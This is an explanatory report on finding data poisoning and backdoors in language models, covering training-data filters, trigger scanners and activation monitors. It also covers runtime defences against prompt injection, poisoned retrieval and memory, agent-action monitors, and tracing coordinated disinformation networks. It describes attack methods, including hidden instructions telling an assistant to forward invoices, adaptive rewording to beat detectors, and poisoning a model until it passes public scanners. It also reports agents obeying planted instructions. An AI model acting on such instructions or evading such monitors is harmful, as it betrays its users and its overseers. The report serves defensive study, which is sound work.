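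Hash checks don't help with frontrunning, because the published snapshot already contains the bad edit and its hash will match. A developer can instead leave out recent edits until volunteers have had time to reverse the bad ones, but the training data will then lack the newest information. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training collection, which is a larger share than Hu and colleagues poisoned in their main tests.

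A developer can also use provenance to rank sources, for instance by favouring sites with a long history under one owner. This works only if a source's history predicts what it publishes now. An attacker can contribute to an old and respected site. Excluding all new sites would also remove honest ones, such as local news start-ups, and much of the writing on recent events.

Fine-tuning data has a shorter and more private history than pretraining data, but it often passes through outside contractors. If the developer records who wrote each example, it can recheck everything a person wrote when one of their examples proves to be poisoned.

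### Repeated and unusual text

Poisoned documents have to train a model toward the same behavior, so they often have something in common. Developers already search for duplicates because repeated text wastes training time, and the same search can reveal crude poisoning that reuses text.

A common method for finding near-duplicates breaks each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It then divides the number of runs that two documents share by the number of distinct runs across the two. Two copies of a press release might score 0.9. Two poisoned documents of 1,000 runs each that share only a trigger might have three runs in common and score 3 ÷ 1,997, or 0.0015, so the method would never group them.

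Here it works better to search for phrases that appear on several hundred unrelated sites but almost nowhere else. This search will also find cookie notices, software licences, song lyrics and the instructions that come with a popular website template. Removing all such text would usually do little harm, but a phrase might be the name of a new medicine or a prayer in a language with few speakers. A person or a capable model should therefore read the text around the phrase before the developer deletes anything.

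This search depends on the trigger being rare, so it would not single out one made of ordinary words or file names. Hu and colleagues also varied the subject and style of their documents, so few would be near-duplicates. Their most effective documents read as ordinary technical prose, so a filter for misplaced chat transcripts would miss them too.

Developers can use anomaly search to find individual documents that differ from normal text. One method is to run each document through a small language model and flag those the model predicts very poorly. This should flag the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' documents, but it would also flag poetry, tables of measurements, computer code and writing in a dialect. A model predicts text poorly when its training data contained little like it, so a strict threshold will remove a larger share of the text in languages with little data than of the text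 in English. A developer can reduce this bias by comparing each document with others of the same language and type, if there are enough of them.

### Comparing claims with trusted knowledge

A false medical claim may come from an old website and be written in fluent, ordinary prose. To detect it, a developer needs something to compare it with. One option is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a medicine and the illness it treats.

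Alber and colleagues built a check of this type that picks out medical claims in a text and looks for a matching link in the graph. In their tests, it caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score (a combined measure of recall and precision) of 85.7%. Those two figures imply a precision of about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was wrong.

These rates are for checking a model's answers, not its training documents. The algorithm checks a model's output against fixed relationships in the graph, according to the published abstract of *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. A developer could run a similar check on training text, but the precision would probably be lower, because false medical claims probably make up a much smaller share of that text than of the harmful answers in a test.

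The method assumes that the graph is correct and current and covers the subject. A true finding published last week will look unsupported if nobody has added it yet. The check can also flag a page that repeats a myth to refute it, or a history of medicine that describes what doctors believed in 1850. If the developer deletes all of these, the model will be worse at explaining how medical opinion changes and at answering someone who believes the myth. A milder response is to send mismatches to a specialist, or to give more weight to trusted pages on the same subject.

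A knowledge graph is no use against most backdoors, since a trigger followed by gibberish makes no factual claim.

### Patterns inside the model

A developer can train a model on the suspect data and examine how the model represents each example, instead of judging the text itself. As the model processes an example, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which tend to be similar for examples the model treats alike. If the model has learned a backdoor, the activations of poisoned examples may share a pattern that no one reading the text would notice.

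Two methods from 2018 use this idea. Both were designed for classifiers, where every training example has a label.

Tran, Li and Madry's method, called spectral signatures, takes all examples with one label and does the following.

1. It records each example's activations and subtracts the average.
2. It finds the direction in which the examples differ most from one another.
3. It measures how far each example lies from the average in that direction, and squares the distance to get a score.
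4. It removes the examples with the highest scores, and the developer trains the model again.

For instance, suppose 10,000 examples share a label, and the poisoned ones lie 10 units away from the clean ones in the direction that represents the trigger. Clean examples have a variance of 1 in that direction and 3 in another direction, which represents their language. If 500 examples (5%) are poisoned, they add 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance in the trigger direction, for a total of 5.75. This is more than the 3 in the language direction, so the trigger direction now has the greatest variance, and the poisoned examples get much higher scores than the rest.

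If only 10 examples (0.1%) are poisoned, they add just 0.1, for a total of 1.1, so the method selects the language direction instead. It then removes the examples in the least typical language and leaves the poisoned ones in place.

Activation clustering, which researchers at IBM proposed the same year, divides the examples with each label into two groups. It starts with two centre points, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A small, compact group is suspicious, and a person can read some of its examples to see what they have in common. But the method divides any set of examples in two, even a clean one. Clean customer complaints, for example, might split into a large English group and a small Spanish one.

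Both methods need poisoned examples to make up a noticeable share of the group being examined. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports a similar limit for principal component analysis, which also looks for the directions of greatest difference. In a backdoored model, it separated prompts with the trigger from those without it when 313 prompts contained the trigger, but not when only 10 did.

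Poisoned examples are much harder to find in pre-training data, because the data has no labels and 250 poisoned documents in a billion make up only 0.000025% of it. The methods are better suited to fine-tuning sets, or to a small group of documents that another check has already selected.

### When every example looks harmless

Some poisoned examples contain no harmful content, so a filter that looks for dangerous answers would miss them. *The 'Sure' Trap* describes a fine-tuning attack in which each planted answer is just a word of agreement. The model learns to comply when the trigger appears, and it generates the harmful content itself.

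Poisoned data can also seem harmless when a developer tests it separately. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples that have little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean ones. In one experiment, they told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, always answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists made for other users, the copy gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

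Every poisoned example involved both a number task and the name Michael. From these alone, the model could associate the German habit with the task, and the habit didn't appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists had the same task without the habit, which made the name the better explanation. The model then showed the habit in any conversation that mentioned Michael.

The effect also appeared with data other than hidden signals in numbers. In one test, the poisoned examples were tasks on which an assistant had cheated. Training on these examples alone left the rate of harmful or hostile answers at 6.7%, about the same as in the untrained model. Adding clean examples raised the rate to 15.7% under the instructions used in the poisoned examples, but did not change it under normal instructions. An image classifier showed the same pattern.

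The clean data had the strongest effect when it closely matched the poisoned data in task and format. Unrelated instructions did not produce the effect. A company that buys fine-tuning data can therefore get a misleading result if it trains a test model on the new batch alone. It should test the mixture it plans to use, although it still has to find an input that triggers the backdoor. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and knew every trigger, so their experiments do not show how often this happens by accident or in real attacks.

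### Reconstructing a trigger

If planted examples get past the filters, a developer may still find the backdoor in the trained model. So may a company that downloads a model and never sees its training data. Trying triggers at random is impractical because there are too many possible phrases. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the model.

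1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples at this point, including the trigger.
2. It searches the results for recurring pieces of text, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each candidate in front of some ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ from its usual answers.
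4. It keeps the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had poisoned nearly all of them through fine-tuning. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile phrase after the trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

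Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The false-positive rate matters for a website that hosts many models. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner had an 88% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, only about 8% of the models it flagged would be backdoored.

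The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it was often enough to set off the backdoors in these tests. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that alternative trigger words could produce harmful answers. But in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the models mostly ignored phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately train a model to be this precise, which would make a partial match useless.

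The first step is another possible weakness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model would reveal a different type of backdoor in freely generated text, one triggered by an obsessive tone about fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short outputs was related to the subject, and it would not have triggered the backdoor. The experiment tested the idea behind the scanner, not the full scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on meaning leak less readily than fixed phrases.

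Qin, Hua and colleagues tried other methods of reconstructing triggers of this type, assuming that the defender already knew what harmful action to look for. These methods worked on simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner needs no prior knowledge of the harmful behaviour. This is true of its search for candidate triggers, but its final decision used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. Both measures might miss a model that gives subtly bad financial advice after a trigger, even if the scanner had listed the right trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the method works best when a trigger leads to a fixed response. It also says the scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only send requests to a model cannot use the scanner.

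### Watching activations for signs of a trigger

A developer who can't find the trigger may still detect when somebody uses it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that read a model's activations. In test models with known backdoors, the probes detected with an AUC above 99% when the model was about to misbehave, in some cases without any examples of the trigger.

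Zhong and Raghunathan got a less encouraging result from similar probes on a different model. The probes separated harmful prompts from harmless ones but couldn't fully separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. One possible explanation is that a trigger can make a model represent a harmful request as harmless, as the critical-neuron study found. The model then complies, and a probe for harmfulness misses the request.

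In a harmless test setting with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. The researchers knew the triggers, so they could look for matching features. They also found that a feature that detects a trigger does not necessarily control what the model does next, so switching it off might leave the backdoor working.

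### Examining what fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan's method applies to a fine-tuned model whose base model is known, such as one of the many versions of Llama that people share online. It starts by subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.

A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the directions in which this difference has the largest effect. The method takes the 20 strongest directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer of the model, then records the highest and lowest values that the model's activations reach in each direction during normal conversations. If a new conversation produces a value outside one of these ranges, the system flags the conversation and widens the range to include that value.

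False positives become rarer as the system processes more conversations. After *n* conversations from the same source, the next one has about a 1 in *n* chance of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With *t* directions, the false-positive rate is at most about 2*t* ÷ *n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions (32 × 2 × 20), so the system would need about 256,000 normal conversations to guarantee a rate below 1%. In practice the directions overlap, so the rate can fall sooner.

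The researchers tested nine combinations of trigger and fine-tuning method. In eight, the system flagged between 93% and 100% of conversations containing the trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 66.67%, although the paper's text gives the range for all nine as 93% to 100%. False-positive rates stayed below 1% in all nine. On five published models with backdoors, the system caught at least 98.7% of triggered prompts, while an earlier method called BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% at a false-positive rate of 2%.

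Zhong and Raghunathan think the ninth result was low because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal conversations. Detection improved considerably when they repeated the test with other words. This supports their explanation, but it also shows that an attacker could weaken the method by choosing common words as triggers. The triggers that worked best for Hu and colleagues were also ordinary text.

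The system will also treat a trigger as normal if it already appears in the conversations used to set the ranges, because the ranges grow to include it. The system can warn a company about an active backdoor, but it has nothing to flag until someone uses the trigger, so it can't show that an unused model is clean.

The subtraction also relies on the base model being clean. A backdoor planted in pre-training is in both sets of weights, so most of it may disappear from the difference. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base therefore offers little protection against the attack that Hu and colleagues demonstrated. Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on a model's weights alone, and it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

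### What a passed test is worth

How much a passed test lowers the probability of a backdoor depends on which backdoors the test can detect. Suppose 1% of the models in a public library have a backdoor, and a scanner detects 88% of them. A model that passes then has about a 0.12% chance of containing one. But if half of the backdoors are types the scanner can't detect, it will catch only 44% overall, and the chance after a pass is about 0.56%. The company using the scanner has no direct way to know which figure applies.

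Like second checks on accounts, additional tests for poisoned data help most when they use information that earlier tests did not. For example, a provenance check can catch a bad source whose text looks normal, and a trigger scanner can detect a backdoor that entered through a trusted source.

Published detection rates were also measured on attacks that weren't designed to avoid the detector. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, poisoned most of their test models themselves, using a standard recipe. An attacker who shares a finished model can run a published scanner on it first and upload only a version that passes. Someone who poisons web pages has less control, because they don't know how the developer will filter the data, train the model or test the result. The developer can preserve that advantage by keeping some of its checks private and changing them between models.

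## Recognising poisoned content that reaches a running system

Even if a developer removes planted documents from its training data, the deployed system can still encounter others in the new web pages, files and emails it reads. Checks at this stage can use what the user asked for and what the model is about to do, which are not available when checking training data.

### The path of one document

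Suppose a company's AI assistant can read suppliers' websites, search company files, send email and pay invoices. An intruder alters one supplier's page. In one version, the intruder adds a hidden instruction for AI assistants to forward recent invoices to an outside address. In the other, the intruder adds a false notice that the supplier has a new bank account. Either way, the company can check for the attack at five points.

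1. The assistant's software downloads the page. A check on the source can look at who controls the site and how recently the page changed.
2. The software splits the page into passages and stores them. A check on the text can scan each passage before anyone asks about it.
3. An employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and the software retrieves the stored passages that most resemble the request, perhaps five of them. A check on retrieval can compare these passages and drop any that look suspicious.
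4. The model reads the request and the passages together and proposes a tool call, such as a payment. A check on the action can hold the call until another model or a person approves it.
5. The model saves a note about the supplier for later sessions. A check on the memory write can reject the note or label it with its origin.

An early check needs to run only once per document and protects everyone who would have read it, while a late check can use more evidence but must run every time the assistant acts.

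| Check | Hidden instruction | False bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Suspicious if the site is unfamiliar or the page has just changed | The same |
| Text | Often recognisable as an order to the assistant | Reads like any other notice |
| Retrieval | May stand out from ordinary passages | Stands out only if another passage gives the old account |
| Proposed action | Forwarding invoices does not serve the request | Paying the supplier is what the employee asked for |
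| Memory write | A standing order is odd in a note about a supplier | Looks like a useful fact |

The hidden instruction is easier to catch because it is meant to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Catching the false bank account requires other evidence of which account is right.

### Finding instructions in text

Harmless text often contains instructions. A recipe includes steps such as heating the oven, and an article about computer security may quote a hidden instruction in full. Whether a sentence is suspicious therefore depends on the surrounding text and the user's request.

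Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, built a detector that uses both. It represents the meaning of three texts as lists of numbers: the sentence being checked, the user's request together with the whole document, and that combined text without the sentence. The difference between the last two lists shows how much the sentence changes the meaning of the whole. "Send the payment to this account" might change little in an invoice that the user wants to pay, but a lot in a hotel review. A small classifier uses the sentence's own list and the difference to decide whether the sentence is malicious. The system deletes the sentences it flags and passes the rest to the agent.

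The researchers tested the detector on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in which an agent comes across planted instructions while doing ordinary work such as banking or booking travel. They used the standard attacks and then adaptive ones, in which software keeps rewriting the planted text until it gets past the defence. The table compares the detector with two other text filters, DataFilter and PIGuard, and with Progent, which limits what the agent may do. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model.

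| Defence | Standard attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% | 65.8% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% | 64.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% | 44.5% |
| Progent | 7.9% | 7.8% | 62.0% |
| Context-aware detector | 0.0% | 8.0% | 57.6% |

PIGuard did as well as the context-aware detector against the standard attacks. When the attacks were reworded, both detectors got worse, but PIGuard did worse than the context-aware detector. Progent did about as well as the context-aware detector against adaptive attacks and interfered less with ordinary work. But on AgentDyn, a harder set with longer tasks, an agent under Progent completed only 6.7% of tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 36.7% under the context-aware detector and 46.7% with no defence.

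With the context-aware detector running, the agent failed about one in eight of the tasks it would otherwise have completed on AgentDojo, and about one in five on AgentDyn. These losses came from false positives, in which the detector presumably deleted some sentences the agent needed.

Liu and colleagues also trained versions of the detector on paraphrased attacks. With enough of this training, no adaptive attack on AgentDojo succeeded, though the number of completed tasks fell a little further. The best amount of training varied by type of work. It greatly improved security in banking tasks and barely affected the agent's usefulness, but in tasks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it made the agent much less useful and improved security little. A company would therefore have to tune the detector on its own documents. The detector also works on whole sentences, so if an attacker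 puts an instruction inside a sentence that the user needs, removing the instruction also removes the information the user needs.

### Judging what the agent does

A monitor can check whether the agent acts on suspicious text instead of looking for the text itself. Pramod and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 6,200 agent transcripts, using 17 monitor configurations. Some transcripts contain injected instructions, and others contain decomposition attacks, in which the user splits up a harmful task.

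To make the injection transcripts, the researchers took recorded AgentDojo runs and cut them off soon after the planted instruction reached the agent. The model Gemma 4 then wrote three kinds of continuation. In the first, the agent obeys the instruction and also finishes the user's task. In the second, it obeys the instruction and abandons the user's task. In the third, it ignores the instruction and does the user's task. The researchers counted the first two as harmful and the third as harmless.

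Two monitors that judged the agent's actions separated harmful from harmless transcripts with an AUC of about 0.99. A monitor that read the same conversation but judged the content of the messages scored 0.52, close to chance.

The content monitor appears to have reached only 0.52 because it detected the planted instructions in the harmless transcripts too. It gave its highest suspicion score to 63% of those transcripts, and it could not tell whether the agent had obeyed. A provider that wants to stop hijacked agents needs the action monitor, but for one that wants to find and remove the altered page, an alarm is useful even when the agent ignored the instruction.

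Judging actions and judging content worked about equally well on decomposition attacks, with AUCs of about 0.95 and 0.96. The harmless transcripts in this test come from users with harmless tasks, so suspicious content is a useful sign of an attack.

### The harm window

A monitor can flag the right transcript but raise the alarm too early or too late. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the attacker's final goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

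Their example is a decomposition attack with 72 messages, numbered from 0. The user wants to steal a company's financial data.

- At message 14, the agent drafts an email that tries to trick employees into giving up their passwords. The window has not opened, because a draft alone harms nobody.
- At message 25, the agent says it will send the email to employees. The window opens.
- By message 51, the agent has collected passwords from the replies and is using them to log in.
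- At message 67, the agent says it will send the stolen data to the attacker, and at message 68 it does so. The window closes.

An alarm at message 1 is too early because the user has only asked for public information, and one at message 71 is too late to prevent anything.

The researchers set each monitor to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The action monitor that read the whole conversation caught 94% of decomposition attacks, but its first alarm fell inside the window in only 43%. The best monitor's did so in 50%. For injected instructions, the action monitor's first alarm fell inside the window in 95%, even though the typical window is only two messages long. An injected instruction usually leads straight to a harmful act, whereas a decomposition attack builds up gradually.

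Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. This is a less serious failure than it appears from the score, since many providers would be glad to stop the agent while it was drafting the email. Of the 21 early alarms the researchers checked, only one came before anything harmful appeared in the conversation. Allowing alarms up to four messages before the window raised the scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 percentage points. But early alarms can interrupt agents that would have behaved well. In a separate test, most action monitors flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm.

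The test conditions were very different from those of a working service. Gemma generated the agents' replies and the simulated tool results, and all the injections used one style of attack, a message falsely attributed to the user. The 10% false-alarm allowance is also very high. On a service that runs a million agent sessions a day, it would permit about 100,000 false alarms a day.

The injection tests also cover only instructions that give the agent a new task. Pramod and colleagues distinguish these from attacks that feed an agent wrong data for the task it already has. The false bank account is the second type. The assistant makes the payment the employee asked for, so an action monitor may find nothing wrong.

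### False claims and corroboration

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents. Planting five texts per question in a database of millions produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer 90% of the time. The size of the database gives little protection because the model reads only the few passages that best match the question, and all of those may be planted.

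Simple filters did badly against this attack. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) lists the original results. A filter for unnatural text had an AUC of 0.25 on one collection, so it usually rated the planted texts as more natural than the genuine ones. A language model had written the planted texts, so they read smoothly. A filter for exact duplicates removed none of them, because the attacker had generated each one separately. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time.

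Newer defences compare the retrieved passages with one another. *DenialRAG* (2026) describes two of them. RobustRAG splits the passages into groups, gets a separate answer from each group and takes a vote. TrustRAG clusters the passages and removes those that conflict with the others or with what the model learned in training. Both need honest passages that address the question. If only one page in the company's files gives the supplier's bank account, the defence has only that page to compare with a false one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that a single planted text per question can be enough for an attack to succeed.

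Comparing passages also fails when most of them are planted. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested a detector that looks for unusual patterns in how well the passages match the question. When one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the detector stopped 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. When all five were planted, it stopped none, probably because no normal passages remained for comparison.

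The same study found that the usual way of scoring these defences can mislead, because it counts answers that mention the attacker's claim only to reject it. In one test with a single planted passage, the claim appeared in 60 of 100 answers both with and without TrustRAG. When another model judged whether each answer endorsed the claim, the count fell from 35 without TrustRAG to 11 with it, though the judge was unsure about nine or ten answers in each case. By the same measure, telling the model to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the count from 35 to 61.

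Mohanty and colleagues combined three defences. The first screens documents as they enter the database, the second ranks retrieved passages by how trustworthy they seem, and the third checks whether three models from different companies agree. Together, the defences cut the original attack's success rate from 79% to 1%. The researchers then changed how the planted documents were presented, but not their false claims. The first defence missed all 500 documents they tested, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence.

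The other two layers failed together because they relied on the same retrieved passages. Three models that read the same false evidence tend to give the same false answer. In one setting, agreement between the models reached 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost every time. On two of the three collections tested, the ranking and the vote stopped being reliable once planted text made up a fifth to a quarter of the retrieved passages, or about one passage in a system that retrieves five.

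Corroboration is therefore useful only if the sources are independent. Five pages written by one attacker count as one source, even if they agree. Checking a claim against an outside authority can give better evidence than a vote. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) points out that methods of this type compare sources with one another but don't check figures against an official table. A building code has such a table. Similarly, a company can confirm a new bank account by calling a phone number it already holds, and Alber and colleagues' medical knowledge graph can be used to check claims about medicines. For a restaurant review or a breaking news story, there may be no such authority.

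### Tracing a wrong answer to a document

When a false claim reaches a user, the operator needs to find the document it came from before another user asks the same question. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a user's report of a wrong answer. It retrieves the passages that best match the question and asks a language model whether each one would lead to that answer. It removes those that would, retrieves replacements and repeats the process until enough harmless passages remain. Its accuracy was between 97.4% and 99.6% on the three attacks the researchers tested.

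*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, tested RAGForensics on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. RAGForensics missed 79% of the texts planted by one of these attacks in one collection and 87% in another, because instructions inside the texts misled the model judging them. The researchers' replacement, RAGOrigin, relies on measurements instead of a model's judgement.

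1. It ranks the stored texts by how closely they match the question and divides them into batches of five.
2. It gives the model one batch at a time and checks whether the wrong answer comes back. It stops when half the batches tested have not produced the wrong answer. If the first batch produces it and the second does not, the search ends with ten candidates.
3. It scores each candidate on how well it matches the question, by two different measures, and on how likely it makes the wrong answer.
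4. It divides the candidates into two groups by score and labels the higher-scoring group as responsible.

In the main tests, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean candidate texts and missed fewer than 1% of the planted ones. Deleting the texts it flagged reduced the success rate of every attack to 1% or less. Tracing one report took about two seconds on a server with eight graphics processors.

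The last step always puts some texts in the "responsible" group, even if no document caused the model's mistake. RAGForensics includes a test for this, in which the operator removes the suspected texts and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer returns, the cause probably lies elsewhere, and the operator should restore the texts.

Both methods look for the document that caused an answer, whether or not that document is false. RAGForensics even prompts its judging model to ignore whether the answer is correct. If someone falsely reports a correct answer as wrong, the search will lead to a legitimate page. RAGOrigin was tested under the assumption that users report honestly. An operator should therefore confirm that the answer is wrong before removing anything, and set suspect documents aside instead of deleting them. The methods will also trace a wrong answer to a legitimate page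 that is merely out of date, so a match does not show that anyone planted the page.

### Poisoned memory

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) explains that a false statement saved to memory can return in every later session that involves the same subject, so the assistant may keep using the false bank account after the supplier repairs its page. *The Price of Safety* (2026) sorts the defences by whether they act before the system stores an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before the entry affects a decision.

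The simplest defence is to store less. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents running on the same model and found that attacks succeeded much less often against OpenClaw, which is more selective about what it stores, than against HERMES. Defences designed for prompt injection failed against entries that looked like ordinary facts, policies or past experiences. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes holding untrusted notes in a separate store until the software approves them, and limiting trusted memory to structured entries that carry little authority. The drawback is that the agent can no longer rely on free-form notes in the same way.

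*Utility Under Attack* tested a defence at the retrieval stage that ranked memories by similarity plus a bonus for trusted sources. The results were statistically indistinguishable from having no defence, and the study found no usable setting for the bonus. It suggested reserving some retrieval slots for trusted sources instead, but did not build that design.

Any defence that depends on the origin of content has to keep track of that origin when an agent rewrites the content. An agent may read a web page and save a summary of it. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes how the summary then looks like the agent's own harmless memory, with no sign that it came from an untrusted site. The paper proposes that a trusted part of the system record the summary's true origin and limit what it can authorise, however often the agent rewrites it. *MemLineage* (2026)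 cryptographically signs each memory entry and records which entries the model derived from which others. Its checks take less than a millisecond per operation.

A record of this kind would also let the operator roll back a poisoned memory selectively. Suppose the assistant saved the false account number on 1 March and later used it in a payment schedule and a summary of suppliers. The operator would block the original note, then use the record to find the schedule and the summary, and rebuild both from clean sources. Without the record, the safest course is to restore a copy of the memory from February, which also discards every good note written since.

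If the operator notices only that something has gone wrong, it first has to find the memory entry responsible. *MemAudit* (2026) addresses this problem, which is similar to tracing a wrong answer to the document that caused it. Rolling back the memory does not undo the actions the agent took based on it. If a poisoned entry has affected payments since 1 March, for example, someone still has to review those payments and try to recover the money.

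### The user is often the victim

In the hidden-instruction version of the attack, the provider's logs show an employee's account trying to send confidential invoices to a stranger. The employee did nothing wrong and may not know it happened. In Liu and colleagues' threat model, too, a third party plants the text and the user's agent is the target.

When an altered page triggers a flag in a customer's assistant, the flag belongs in a record about the page. A provider that adds it to the account's history will build a case against the victim. If the assistants of 5,000 customers read the same altered page in one week, the provider will record 5,000 flags containing identical text. Providers use shared wording to help link accounts, so these customers could look like members of a single campaign.

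Pramod and colleagues favour action monitors because they work whether the danger comes from the user or from a web page. This also means that an alarm does not show whether the user is the attacker or the victim. Before the provider counts the alarm against anyone, it has to find out whether the instruction was in the user's own message, a tool result, a retrieved passage or a stored memory. This is straightforward if the log labels each piece of text with its sender. It is harder if the instruction entered memory months ago, because the provider may have deleted the log of that session. The current session would then show only the user's request and the agent's harmful act. If the provider keeps a record of where each memory came from, it can use that record to clear the user as well as to help find the poison.

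The provider should stop the action, keep the planted text away from the agent and tell the user what the agent tried to do. If the agent has already revealed a password, the user needs to know quickly. Suspending the user's account would add to the harm and might cut off the person best able to explain where the document came from.

Some attackers will pose as victims, for example by putting a forbidden instruction in a file, uploading it and blaming the file. One such upload proves little, since people often share documents they did not write, and security testers upload such files as part of their job. The evidence is stronger if the user wrote the file, if the harm would fall on someone else and if similar files keep arriving after the provider has explained the problem. The provider can then add the uploads to the account's history as evidence of the user's own conduct.

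## Tracing poisoned content to a coordinated effort

When an operator traces a wrong answer to a planted page, removing the page solves the problem only if nobody planted others. Investigators looking for others usually have no account records to compare, so they work from public material, such as the text, the sites that carry it and records of who runs those sites.

### Signs that planted items belong together

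| Shared feature | What it suggests | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Page template | One developer built the sites | A popular free design |
| Pattern in domain names | One buyer registered them | A chain of local news sites |
| Server or IP address | One party pays for the hosting | A hosting company with thousands of customers |
| Same article within minutes | One program publishes to every site | Subscribers to the same news agency |
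| Links between the sites | An effort to raise them in search results | Ordinary citation |
| Same instruction to AI systems | One author or one tool | People copying a published example |
| Same beneficiary | A common motive | Strangers who support the same cause |

As with accounts, a shared feature is stronger evidence of coordination when fewer unrelated sites have it. Changes that sites make at the same time can be especially useful. If ten sites move to the same new server in one week, somebody probably moved them together. Check First's *Noise Without Effect* (2026) used links between IP addresses to argue that the Social Design Agency, a private Russian company that runs influence operations, had taken over the hosting of other media sites by May 2026.

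Investigators can also trace a single story by sorting its copies by publication time, noting which page cites which, and looking for names or translation errors that pass from one copy to the next. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors push multilingual biolab hoax targeting Armenia* (2025) did this for a false claim that Western drug companies had tested steroids on Armenian women and children. An English-language site called londontimes.live published it on 2 May, citing the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian body linked to the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. The story then spread in at least seven languages. Some who republished it were not Russian, and people may copy a story because they believe it, so republishing it doesn't by itself make someone part of the operation.

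### Four separate findings

Reports about poisoned content often run together four findings that need different evidence.

1. Somebody planted the content. The features in the table can support this.
2. They meant it for AI systems. The best evidence is an instruction addressed to an AI system, or the planners' own documents.
3. A system took it in. A chatbot's citation shows that its search found the page. Only the developer can usually check whether the page was in the training data.
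4. The system's answers changed as a result. This requires comparing answers with and without the content.

A model's answers can change even when nobody was targeting AI. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese media, which long predates chatbots.

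### Who runs the Pravda network, and for whom

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 sites, separate from those at Pravda.ru, that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. There is strong evidence that one operator runs it. According to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), many of the sites' names follow one pattern, as in NATO.news-pravda.com and Trump.news-pravda.com. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites' administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, roughly seven a minute, which implies automation.

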